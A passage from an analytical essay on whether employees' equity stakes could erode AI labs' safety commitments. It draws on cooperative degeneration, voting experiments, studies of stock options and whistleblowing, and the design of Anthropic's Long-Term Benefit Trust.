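Workers can also lose control of a cooperative gradually, without a sale. The British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb argued in 1914 that worker cooperatives tend to become "associations of capitalists", in which a shrinking group of members controls a growing number of hired workers. Later writers developed this into the "degeneration thesis", which holds that cooperatives must either fail commercially or turn into conventional businesses (Errasti, Bretos and colleagues, 2018).

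The economists Avner Ben-Ner and Hajime Miyazaki each formalised the idea in 1984. Their reasoning depends on the gap between what a member earns and what a hired worker costs. Suppose a cooperative with 100 members earns £5 million a year before paying anyone, so each member receives £50,000, while the going wage for the same work is £30,000. When a member retires, the others can admit a new member, who will also take £50,000, or hire an employee for £30,000 and share the £20,000 difference, which gives each of the 99 remaining members about £200 more a year.

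The incentive grows each time they make this choice. Each member receives £70,000 when there are 50 members and 50 employees, and £230,000 when there are 10 members and 90 employees. No one votes to abolish the cooperative, but it ends up as a small group of owners employing everyone else. The theory applies only to successful cooperatives, because members who earn no more than the market wage gain nothing by hiring.

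The evidence doesn't support this prediction very well. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* examined French producer cooperatives from 1970 to 1979 and found that many were still healthy after fifty years. Their proportion of hired workers, productivity and profitability showed no sign of degeneration. *Do worker cooperatives degenerate?* found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay also did not behave as the models predict, though it noted that the country's institutions might be part of the reason. *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?* (Burdin, 2014) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were less likely to close than conventional ones, apparently because they offered more stable employment.

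Research on Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements meant to rely on their own members' labour, suggests why some groups resist financial incentives better than others. Many kibbutzim hired outsiders under economic pressure, but those with a strong shared ideology were far less likely to do so, according to GEO's summary of work by Simons and Ingram. People who believe in a mission can apparently resist a financial incentive for a long time, at least where they live together and can see who is departing from the mission.

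Cooperative members face a weaker temptation than most of the employee-owners who sold. In the example, replacing one member brings each of the others £200 a year, so they would have to replace dozens of colleagues to become rich, whereas a bus driver could collect £35,000 from a single vote to sell.

### What separates the companies that sold

The table compares the main cases. The figure for Preston Bus assumes equal stakes.

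| Company | What employees owned | Possible gain each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Buses South, 1996 | Shares in their own names | About £10,000 | Sold |
| Strathclyde Buses, 1996 | Shares in their own names | About £35,000 | Sold |
| Preston Bus, 2009 | Shares in their own names | About £20,000 | Sold |
| New Belgium, 2019 | Shares in individual retirement accounts | Over $100,000 for more than 300 people | Sold |
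| Orona and Ulma, 2022 | Cooperative membership | No payout, but an end to the 10% contribution | Left Mondragon, still worker-owned |
| John Lewis, 1999 | A share of profits, but no shares | £30,000 to £100,000 in theory | No vote, no sale |

The employees who approved sales all had a personal claim to part of the price, and companies whose employees had no such claim remained employee-owned. The size of the gain explains much less about whether a company was sold, since John Lewis's partners might have received as much from a sale as Strathclyde's drivers did.

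Other differences could account for some of this pattern. The bus companies were small businesses in a very difficult market, and all except Preston Bus had been employee-owned for only a few years. John Lewis was large and profitable, and had been employee-owned for 70 years. Spear says employee ownership can be seen as a financial investment or as workplace democracy, and he expects it to be temporary when it is seen as an investment. He cites a study of 18 Dutch companies in which workers sometimes sold their shares after a crisis, either because holding them had become too risky or because it seemed a good time to take a profit. People who see their shares as an investment may also be more likely to work at companies that offer tradable ones.

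Lab staff look more like the bus drivers than like John Lewis's partners. They hold shares or options in their own names, many acquired recently and cheaply, and most of the harm from a weaker safety commitment would fall on outsiders. But a driver could make a fortune from his shares only if the whole company was sold and gave up its independence. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee there can sell her vested shares on the stock market, after any waiting period, without changing the company's safety mission.

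Employees who vote to drop an AI lab's costly safety rule keep their shares, which might then rise in price. Such a vote is more like the votes at Orona and Ulma to leave the Mondragon group of cooperatives than like a vote to sell a company. Members of Orona and Ulma kept their company and their jobs, and stopped paying for a commitment that mainly benefited others. At least 70% of those voting chose to leave, even though they had no shares to sell.

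## Experiments on voting when money and principle conflict

The bus drivers who sold their companies may have wanted the money, feared for their jobs or followed their union, and no one can tell from the result of a ballot which of these motives mattered. Experimenters can separate motives better because they decide how much money is at stake, who receives it and how likely each vote is to change the result. But they can seldom afford to offer each participant more than about $100.

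### Are people more generous when their vote hardly counts?

In 1971 the economist Gordon Tullock imagined someone who would rather keep $100 than give it to charity, but who likes to feel charitable. If a collector asks her for $100, she refuses. If her town votes on a tax that takes $100 from everyone for charity, she may vote yes, because a vote with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result has an expected cost of 10 cents. A majority could therefore approve a donation that none of them would have made alone. Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting. If this theory is right, owning shares is less likely to sway employees' votes against a lab's safety mission when thousands of them vote.

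Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, review nine tests of the theory. They count two that clearly support it, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it.

Tyran's *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2004) is one of the studies that failed to support the low-cost theory. In classroom experiments, Tyran gave 220 people about $10 each and had them vote on whether to donate it. In one version, everyone had to give up the money if the proposal passed, including those who had voted no. In another, only those who had voted yes had to pay if it passed. Tyran also varied the approval the proposal needed, from 1% to 99%, and asked participants how they expected the others to vote. Under the low-cost theory, people who expected a lopsided result should have voted yes more often, since their own vote would make no difference. Overall, they did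 not. Participants voted yes more often when they expected others to do so, a pattern known as bandwagon voting.

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) reports results that fit the theory. Its 104 participants, in groups of 4 to 24, chose between an option that paid the voters more and a fairer option that produced more money for the group as a whole. Eligible voters could abstain or pay a small fee to vote. The experimenters then drew one eligible voter at random and applied that person's choice to everyone, so each voter's chance of deciding the outcome was 9% with eleven eligible voters and 100% with one. As this chance rose, more people voted for the selfish option and somewhat fewer for the fair one. Fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

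*Non-consequentialist voting* (Shayo and Harel, 2012) is the most careful attempt to separate principled votes from careless ones. When a vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome, a selfish voter has little reason to concentrate and may pick the generous option by mistake. Shayo and Harel therefore added a third option. It paid the decisive voter no more than the selfish option did and paid the others less, so only a careless or spiteful voter would choose it. The 360 participants voted in groups of six on how to divide $50. Four members of each group shared the money, and the other two were observers who gained nothing either way.

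Among the members with a stake, 29% voted to share the money equally when they had a 24% chance of deciding the outcome, and 40% did when the chance was one in ten thousand. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Shayo and Harel conclude that at least 12.5% of participants cared how they voted regardless of the vote's effect.

Between 75% and 100% of the observers, by contrast, chose the equal split, however likely their vote was to count. Having money at stake made far more difference than the chance of casting the decisive vote. When that chance was one in ten thousand, a vote for the whole $50 was worth only half a cent on average, yet 60% of voters with a stake still didn't choose the equal split. They seem to have voted as if the money depended on their vote.

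In other experiments, many people's votes hardly depended on their chance of deciding the outcome. Fischer asked 82 students in 1996 whether A$200 should go to charity or to a student drawn from the class, and changed the voting rule eight times. Only 20 ever changed their answer. Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014) gave 459 people $5, $10 or $15 each and let groups of nine vote on equalizing the amounts. About half the choices favoured equality, and the chance of casting the deciding vote made no difference. But Bischoff and Egbert (2013), who repeated Tyran's basic design with 418 people and eight charity votes, found support for the low-cost theory, for bandwagon voting and for ordinary concern about the cause.

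| Study | Participants | How the group decided | More generous when a vote mattered less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, 1996 | 82 | Several rules, including majority vote | Weak evidence |
| Tyran, 2004 | 220 | Vote with a required level of approval | No |
| Feddersen and colleagues, 2009 | 104 | One voter drawn at random | Yes |
| Shayo and Harel, 2012 | 360 | One voter drawn at random | Weak evidence |
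| Bischoff and Egbert, 2013 | 418 | Majority vote | Yes |
| Kamenica and Egan Brad, 2014 | 459 | Majority vote or random draw | No |

Each kind of vote produced both positive and negative results, so neither the voting rule nor the sample size explains the disagreement. Tyran and Wagner blame the limits of both methods. In a majority vote, the experimenter can't fix anyone's chance of being decisive and has to ask participants what they think it is. A random draw fixes the chance exactly, but it calls attention to a probability that voters normally ignore and makes one person fully responsible for the result.

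The low-cost theory seems to offer a lab's safety mission only weak protection. In the earlier example, an employee with $3 million in shares faced an expected cost of only $600 if she voted for a safety measure. If she behaves like most of Shayo and Harel's voters, she will react as if the cost were closer to the full $300,000 she could lose. Given the bandwagon results, an employee is also more likely to support the measure if she believes most of her colleagues do, so an early show of hands or a public list of signatures could influence the outcome.

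### Sharing the blame

A group vote also lets people share the guilt. In *Moral transgressions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2021), groups of three voted on whether to do something immoral. The more votes the act required, the more often individuals voted for it. Some may have relied on the others to go along with it, but the pattern held even among votes that decided the result, apparently because people felt less guilty when the act needed other people's votes too.

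Many companies use supermajority rules to protect their most important commitments. Requiring 75% or 85% approval may make each voter more willing to vote for an override, but it probably still prevents more overrides than it encourages. Suppose each of three people has a 40% chance of voting for an immoral act when one vote is enough, and a 60% chance when all three must agree. If they decide independently, the act goes ahead 78% of the time under the first rule and 22% under the second.

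Maaser and Stratmann's *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* predicts that committees with very unequal voting power will make immoral choices more often. In its model, members feel bad about voting for the immoral option but share in the gains if it wins. Members with little influence can vote against it and still profit if the powerful members pass it. Powerful members can't count on anyone else to pass it, so they tend to vote for it. At Anthropic, where seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, ordinary employees could oppose an override on principle and still gain from it if the founders approved it. But the founders would bear most of the blame, so they may show more restraint than participants in an anonymous experiment.

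### The Dutch pension fund

In 2018, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a pension fund for Dutch retail workers with €20.8 billion under management, let its members vote on part of its investment policy. The fund already pressed companies to act on three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals: climate, decent work, and peace and justice. Members voted on whether to add a fourth, responsible consumption and production. The board promised in advance to do what the majority chose.

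Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, designed and analysed the vote. They invited 24,776 members, of whom 1,669 voted. About 68% wanted the fourth goal, 11% opposed it and 21% had no opinion. Support did not depend on whether the question asked members to add the goal or leave it out.

These members had some reason to worry about money. Their average income was about €25,000 a year, their contributions had recently risen, and the fund had been unable to raise pensions in line with inflation in eight of the previous ten years. Yet most expected the fourth goal to cost them nothing or didn't know what effect it would have. Only 208 people, about 15% of those who answered the question, thought it would reduce returns. 58% of this group, whose votes are the most relevant to a lab, still supported the goal.

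The fund kept its promise by raising the number of companies it spoke to from 394 to 568 within a year and shifting about €7.5 billion of investments towards companies that scored well on the four goals. Bauer and colleagues then surveyed 3,186 members in 2020. A smaller majority, 56.5%, approved of the extra pressure on companies, and 77% approved of the new choice of investments. Members evidently didn't regret the decision after seeing it carried out, though this time their answers weren't binding.

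Fewer than 7% of the invited members took part, and people who care about sustainability may have been more likely to respond. Supporters of the Dutch Green party were overrepresented by about five percentage points, which is too little to produce such a large majority. The low response rate is a serious problem for estimating what all members think, but it matters less for predicting a real ballot, where non-voters don't count either.

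It is unclear how much the Dutch members thought they were giving up. Nobody told them what a fourth goal would cost, and talking to a few hundred more companies is unlikely to change a pension noticeably. Members of Nationwide and Bradford & Bingley could roughly estimate what they would lose by voting to keep their society mutual, and about half or more voted for the money. The Dutch members faced a vague, distant loss, and most voted for the principle. This comparison fits the idea that people are more willing to override a mission when the payout is large and certain, although the two groups differed in many other ways.

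### How owning shares changes political views

The pension fund's members and most of the laboratory voters were deciding about their own money. In other studies, researchers have examined whether owning shares changes people's votes or political views on matters that do not obviously affect the shares.

Jha and Shayo ran the cleanest of these experiments, reported in *Valuing Peace* (2018; published in Econometrica in 2019). Six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters either to a control group or to receive investments worth about $50 or $100, which tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies or share indices. Participants could trade every week for up to seven weeks and received no political messages. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys, which they did not connect with the investments.

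The investments reduced support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, by four to five percentage points, from 36% in the control group. Support for left-wing parties that wanted to restart the talks rose by four to six points, from 25%. These are large effects for so little money, and investing $50 had almost as much effect as investing $100.

Narrow financial self-interest doesn't explain the result. Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so people who still held shares on election day had a small financial reason to vote for the left. But the experimenters had made some participants sell before the election, and the effect was at least as strong among them. Jha and Shayo conclude that the participants had reassessed the risks. Participants had become more likely to think that peace would help the economy and more willing to accept specific concessions. Signs of an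 effect on voting intentions remained a year later.

*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) found a shift in the opposite political direction in Finland. It studied the conversion of customer-owned local telephone companies into listed ones, which made their customers what a Tinbergen Institute seminar summary (2009) called involuntary investors. Because these people hadn't chosen to buy shares, their politics can't explain why they owned them. The researchers compared voting in the affected areas before and after the conversions, and with voting elsewhere.

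The final version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* estimates that conversions raised the vote for right-of-centre parties by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. That is an average across everyone in an area, including people who received nothing. If a quarter of an area's voters became shareholders, for example, and only they changed their votes, a two-point rise would mean a shift of eight points among them. The researchers also looked at conversions in which the shares were not publicly listed, and concluded that extra wealth, easier access to cash and taxes were unlikely to be the cause. Owning listed shares seems instead to have changed people's outlook.

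The Israeli and Finnish results are compatible, because Israeli parties divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians and only secondarily over economics. Jha and Shayo's participants moved slightly to the right on economic policy, if at all. Margalit and Shayo found a clearer shift in a later field experiment. According to PoliSciData's summary, people who invested freely moved to the right on questions of merit, personal responsibility and equality.

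The effect may change as the stake grows. Camp (2025) followed people in Britain from 1999 to 2020 and argues that investors lean to the right only while investments provide a small part of their income. As that part increases, they come to support whichever party is in office. Camp argues that people with uncertain investment income want political stability to compensate, and that regular returns make them identify more closely with the institutions that produce them. An engineer with most of her wealth in her employer's shares is an extreme case of someone living off investments. If she reacts as Camp's investors did, her equity may make her loyal to the lab's current leaders, whether they want to keep the safety mission or drop it. Evidence about party politics may not apply to company politics, but this prediction fits the building society members who voted with their boards whichever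 side the boards took.

Most lab staff also hold a different kind of asset from the one that helped Israelis see the cost of conflict. A share index rises and falls with the wider economy, so people who invest in one have reason to think about dangers to everyone. Staff who own shares in their lab are led to focus on one company, and its share price may rise because of a product launch that makes other people less safe.

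### When a stake changes what people believe

People can also protect their money without noticing. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined how people make judgments when they are associated with someone who wants a particular answer. To test whether participants knowingly slanted their answers, the experimenters compared their public statements with their private judgments, including judgments for which they had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgments were also biased and were consistent with the public statements, so the experimenters concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

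Financial auditors face this conflict because they check the accounts of the companies that pay them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe "moral seduction", a process in which professionals don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This can happen without any decision to be dishonest. One explanation is that self-interest affects judgment quickly and automatically, whereas applying a professional duty takes deliberate effort. An auditor may therefore be looking for reasons to approve the accounts before she consciously considers whether they are fair.

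People are also biased when they judge remedies for bias. Research by George Loewenstein and colleagues, described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that doctors and financial planners were less objective when they assessed conflict-of-interest rules for their own profession. Lab employees voting on whether their own shares are a problem would be in much the same position.

In the voting formula, this kind of bias affects H, the estimated harm to other people, and caring more about others doesn't correct it. Suppose a safety measure would cost shareholders $100 billion and prevent an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of the accident is 1.5%, the measure prevents $150 billion of expected harm, and an employee who values strangers as much as herself should vote for it. If she puts the chance at 0.9%, the expected harm is $90 billion, and she should vote against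 it. These two risks are hard to tell apart when the accident has never happened, so she can settle on the lower figure, vote to protect her shares and sincerely believe that she has put safety first.

Having many voters doesn't remove the problem if they all hold the same shares. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more accurate than its members when their errors are independent. If each of 5,000 employees has a 52% chance of judging a safety question correctly, the majority will be right about 99.8% of the time. But if a shared financial interest lowers each person's chance by just four points, to 48%, the majority will be right only about 0.2% of the time.

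This argument has limits. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's participants were not deciding whether to endanger themselves, their families and millions of strangers, and fear can bias people towards caution as easily as greed can bias them towards risk. A financial stake can also improve judgment by giving people a reason to pay attention. Jha and Shayo's investors learned more about the stock market and followed financial news more closely. Lab employees who own shares may likewise take more interest in whether a model could cause a disaster that would ruin the company. Their stake will help them see risks to the share price, but it is more likely to make them overlook risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

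### From $50 to $300,000

Outside the laboratory, self-interest usually has little effect on ordinary citizens' political views, according to the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who reviewed decades of American research in the early 1990s. The main exceptions were cases where the personal stakes were large and clear, such as homeowners voting on their own property taxes. Most policies have a small and uncertain effect on voters' incomes, so voters rely on their values or their party instead.

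A lab vote on a costly safety rule would probably be one of the exceptions because so much money is at stake. However, employees would find their loss much harder to predict than a property tax bill.

The experiments are weak evidence about stakes of this size. The $300,000 that the employee in the example could lose is 6,000 times the $50 that Shayo and Harel's groups divided. If people discount the money by their chance of deciding the vote, the employee has $600 at stake, which is 50 times the maximum of $12 that Shayo and Harel's voters had. But the same experiment suggests that most people don't discount this way, so the larger ratio is probably the better comparison.

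The potential harm is also far larger at a lab, which is a reason to expect more votes for safety. In Tyran's groups of about 30, a decisive yes vote cost the voter $10 and sent roughly $300 to charity, or $30 for every dollar she lost. In the earlier lab example, other people gained about $167,000 for every dollar the employee gave up. A person who would not give $10 to a charity chosen by an experimenter might give up $300,000 to prevent a catastrophe, particularly if she would have $2.7 million left. A retail worker who risks part of a modest pension may be making a greater sacrifice than that employee.

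Lab employees also vote among colleagues, whereas participants in these experiments mostly voted in private and among strangers. Tyran and Wagner think researchers have paid too little attention to people who vote to show others what they stand for. An open vote could make it embarrassing to choose the money at a lab whose staff admire caution, or to choose safety at one where everyone is waiting to sell shares.

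## Studies of whether equity pay changes reporting and risk-taking

Votes are rare at an AI lab. Between votes, engineers decide whether to report worrying test results, and managers decide how much risk to accept. Researchers have studied how equity pay affects both kinds of decision in ordinary companies, where people often have far more at stake than participants in an experiment. But companies choose how to pay people, and those that rely on stock options may differ from others in ways that also affect their conduct.

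### Did companies pay staff to keep quiet?

A company that misreports its accounts usually wants to look more profitable, which raises its share price. The price tends to fall when someone exposes the fraud, so an employee with options has a reason to say nothing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tests whether companies take advantage of this. The study covers 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The comparison group was every company in a database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation (Columbia Business School, 2016).

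The companies accused of misreporting gave their ordinary staff more options than the comparison group did. While the alleged misreporting lasted, their grants covered an average of 2.49% of the company's shares, against 1.62% in the comparison group, according to Posner (2016). The accused companies had granted 2.17% beforehand and granted 1.67% after the misreporting became public.

Larger grants also went with fewer complaints. Grants during the misreporting averaged 1.37% of the shares at companies where an employee had taken the matter to a regulator or the press, and 2.44%, or 78% more, at companies where nobody had. The options that staff had built up over the years showed a similar gap, 3.47% of the shares against 6.14%.

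These figures are consistent with hush money, but also with other explanations. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the accused companies and the rest existed before the misreporting began, so these companies already relied heavily on options. They may have been growing fast and under pressure to keep growing. An inflated share price also makes options more attractive to staff, who may want them less once it collapses. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues accept that it is circumstantial, because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet.

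Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, adds that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies. The comparison of complaints therefore depends on perhaps 70 companies. It also leaves out every company that was never caught, and if options do discourage whistleblowing, they may have worked best at those companies.

The sums per employee look small as well. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 1,000 employees with options over 6.14% of its shares. If a fraud comes out and the price falls by 20%, each employee loses about $12,300 at most, compared with about $6,900 if the options cover 3.47% of the shares. The extra $5,400 seems unlikely to silence many people, since a whistleblower may lose her job in either case. But these are averages, and the senior employees who know most about a fraud probably hold far more options.

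Options may also encourage staff to take part in the misconduct. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that increases in ordinary employees' option pay were associated with more earnings management (shaping reported profits to look better). Staff seem to have done this more through business decisions, such as when to spend money, than through accounting adjustments. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the pattern. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring.

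### What option holders say they would do

In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson surveyed 211 people who had received options as pay, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a more senior manager is inflating profits by recording expenses as assets. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. Participants then rated how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average answer was 5.69, compared with 5.85 for a group of 216 employees, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is weak, though, because more than half of the second group had also held options at some time.

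The terms of the options made some difference to participants' willingness to report the fraud. Willingness was highest, averaging 6.04, when a quarter of the options would vest the next day and were already worth something. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their shares on discovering the fraud, and most participants recognized this as insider trading. Participants risked nothing by saying in a survey that they would report, and with averages so near the top of the scale, many may have just given the respectable answer.

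This result doesn't necessarily contradict Call and colleagues, who counted complaints to regulators and the press. An employee who wants to protect her options may gladly report fraud through a company hotline, because managers could then stop it before it does more damage. Going to a regulator is much more likely to bring down the share price. At a lab, equity may likewise discourage staff from warning the public more than it discourages them from warning the board.

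Whistleblower rewards can change how equity pay affects reporting. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards*, compared restricted shares with shares that managers could sell at any time. Restricted shares could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when a large reward was available but less likely when it wasn't, perhaps because managers who can't sell have to bear any fall in the share price that a report causes. Since August 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Nearly all the cases that Call and colleagues studied came before then, so options may have less influence on fraud reporting today.

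Scheetz (2021), in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise*, found that people in public companies tended to be more willing to report when their shares vested further in the future, while people in private companies were less willing. On that evidence, long vesting would encourage reporting at Anthropic, which is now listed, and discourage it at OpenAI, which is still private.

### How options and shares reward a gamble

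Managers' stock options raise a different problem, because an option gains value when the share price rises but loses little when it falls. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100, and its managers can take a gamble that will either double the price or wipe the company out. The table shows what 10,000 shares, or options over 10,000 shares, would be worth, counting only the profit from exercising the options immediately.

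| Holding | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 | 50% |
| Options to buy at $3 | $970,000 | $1,970,000 | $0 | 49% |
| Options to buy at $80 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | 17% |
| Options to buy at $100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | Anything above zero |

If the gamble has a 30% chance of success, it reduces the company's expected value by 40%. The shareholder's expected wealth falls from $1 million to $600,000, so she should oppose it. But both option holders gain. The expected payoff rises from $200,000 to $360,000 for the holder of $80 options, and from nothing to $300,000 for the holder of $100 options.

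In practice, options with years left to run are worth more than the table shows, so their holders have more to lose. Most people also dislike risk, especially when much of their wealth depends on one company. Theorists therefore disagree about whether options make managers take more risk overall.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn found some support for the distinction in companies whose business had suddenly become riskier. According to WashU's *CEO stock options can lead to increased risk-taking, study finds*, chief executives who held mostly restricted shares, or options priced far below the share price, tended to respond by making the company's cash flow steadier, while those whose pay depended more on large gains tended to gamble. Chicago Booth reports that Shue and Townsend also found that option grants lead executives to take on more risk and debt, though less than people commonly believe.

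Some chief executives are owed a pension or deferred salary, which they could lose if the company failed but which, unlike equity, wouldn't grow if a gamble succeeded. In *Executive compensation and environmental performance*, Benlemlih, Li and Assaf found that US companies whose chief executives had more of this debt-like pay used water, energy and materials better and did more to cut emissions.

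### Chief executives' options and safety

Boards often give chief executives stock options because they expect them to be too cautious. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that an executive can lose her income, reputation and job if a project fails. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) examined in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* whether options also lead to unsafe products. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and calculated the average share of each chief executive's pay that came as options over two years. Companies where that share was higher were more likely to recall a product afterwards, and they had more recalls.

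Raising the share of options in a chief executive's pay from 25% to 75% raised the probability of a recall by 35%, according to press coverage quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). That seems likely to be a proportional increase, which would turn a 10% chance of a recall into a 13.5% chance. The link could have other causes. Companies that launch many new products may pay more in options and also have more to recall, and a recall can mean that a careful company caught its own mistake. Wowak and colleagues found a weaker link where the chief executive was a founder or had served for a long time.

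The pattern is similar for pollution. Minor's *Executive Compensation and Environmental Harm* found that pay packages with strong performance incentives can raise the odds that a company breaks environmental law by 40% to 60% and more than double the size of the harm.

The most careful of these studies, *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024), covers 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. It separately measures how much a chief executive gained when the share price rose and when it became more volatile. Options reward volatility because their holders benefit from large rises and avoid most of the losses from large falls. An increase of one standard deviation in the reward for volatility was associated with 6.7% more violations of safety and labour law, while the reward for a higher share price made no difference.

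That effect is small. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so a 6.7% increase is about one more violation every 37 years. Chircop and colleagues also used a 2005 accounting rule as something close to an experiment. The rule made US companies count options as an expense, and many cut back on them. Violations then fell at the companies the rule affected most, relative to those it affected least. Because the rule had nothing to do with workplace safety, this is better evidence that the options were a cause. The link between options and violations was stronger at companies that laid off many workers or cut discretionary spending, which includes spending on safety.

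Other researchers have found less evidence of an effect. Chircop and colleagues cite one study in which the 2005 rule had little effect on how riskily companies invested and borrowed. In another, pay that rewarded volatility was associated with socially irresponsible conduct before 2007 but not afterwards.

Stock options may even improve safety when ordinary staff hold them. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, used the same accounting rule and found that these options led to lower injury rates. They attribute this to staff staying longer and cooperating more, and the effect was larger where workers could easily change jobs or rely on colleagues' effort. They also ruled out the possibility that injuries only seemed to fall because employees with options reported fewer safety problems.

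The two studies of the 2005 rule are compatible because a chief executive who cuts the safety budget keeps the gain while workers get hurt, but a worker who takes more care protects herself and her colleagues. Chen and colleagues' result is reassuring about hazards inside a lab, but much less so about a model that harms people elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI labs

Lab staff probably have far more money at stake than the employees in these studies did. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million if a public warning cut the price by 20%, compared with about $12,000 in the earlier example. If options discourage whistleblowing at all, equity on this scale could discourage it much more. A lab can also make equity conditional on silence, as OpenAI once did in its exit agreements. But someone with $8 million left can afford to lose her job, unlike a typical office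 worker.

Whistleblower rewards are of limited help to lab staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of securities violations, and building a dangerous model isn't in itself a violation. An employee might qualify if she could show that a lab had misled investors about the danger, but she would still have to wait for the regulator to win a large penalty.

The evidence on options is less worrying for Anthropic than it first appears, because most of its staff's options probably behave like the $3 options in the table. Their average exercise price was so low at the listing that their holders would lose nearly as much as a shareholder if the company collapsed. Recent recruits with exercise prices near the market price have more reason to gamble, but they have less say in what the lab does. The founders hold shares, and the link between options and recalls is weaker at founder-led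 companies, which is also mildly encouraging.

Shareholders still don't bear the harm a failed gamble does to everyone else. Suppose the lab in the example is worth $1 trillion and the gamble has a 60% chance of success. Its expected value rises by $200 billion, so a shareholder who cares only about money, and doesn't mind risk, should accept. If failure would also do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, the expected damage is $4 trillion, twenty times the shareholders' expected gain. She loses her $1 million if the company fails, whether or not it harms anyone else. A long vesting period makes her wait to see whether the gamble fails, but it doesn't make her loss depend on the harm to other people.

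Caskey and Ozel found 10% to 15% more injuries at companies that only just met investors' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers under pressure had cut corners on safety. According to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, the pattern was weaker at companies with many government contracts, which require certain safety standards, and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. Similarly, an AI lab's share price would reflect harm to outsiders more fully if the lab expected to pay for it, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost many times its own value.

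## What the charters of Anthropic and OpenAI let equity holders decide

Owning shares may affect what a lab's staff report and how much risk its managers accept, but equity holders can vote to remove a mission commitment only if the company's legal documents let them. Anthropic and OpenAI have divided voting rights very differently. At both companies, the most important votes are on who sits on the board, because directors and managers, not shareholders, decide whether a model is safe to release.

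### The trust as Anthropic first built it

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave the trust some of stockholders' usual power to elect directors. The trust received Class T shares, which carried no claim on profits. The number of directors it could elect was to grow in stages, from one on a board of five to a majority.

Anthropic also let stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a supermajority agreed. The reported threshold was 75% at first, rising to 85% once the trust had its full powers.

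Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety commitments of AI companies, argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that this clause might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell exactly what stockholders could do to the trust or how easily. The trust's designers had already described the clause as a failsafe. The trust was an experiment, and because the trustees choose their own successors, a mistake in its design might have been permanent without an outside check. The threshold was to rise because Anthropic expected less need to adjust the design later, when the stakes would be higher.

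If 75% of shareholder votes can end the trust, the danger depends on who owns the shares. In a private company with a few dozen large investors, someone could perhaps gather those votes by phone in a week. That would be much harder in a listed company with millions of shareholders. The trustees may also give way to investors who merely threaten to use the clause, and outsiders would never hear of it.

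Anthropic's certificate of incorporation was the public part of its charter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published six weeks before the listing, found no provision in it that let stockholders overrule the trust. The certificate allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes, so any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to lie in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. The certificate also referred to an unpublished "voting agreement", which might bind the trust to choose directors in particular ways.

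The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so that the trust could try to stop them through its directors. The trust has no say in daily management or strategy.

Its membership has changed too. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees could still appoint directors who understand the technology, but they would have to rely on others to identify them.

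### Five classes of share

Anthropic rebuilt its voting structure for the November 2026 listing. The table lists the share classes Anthropic described in its October filing, with details from Lichtenberg.

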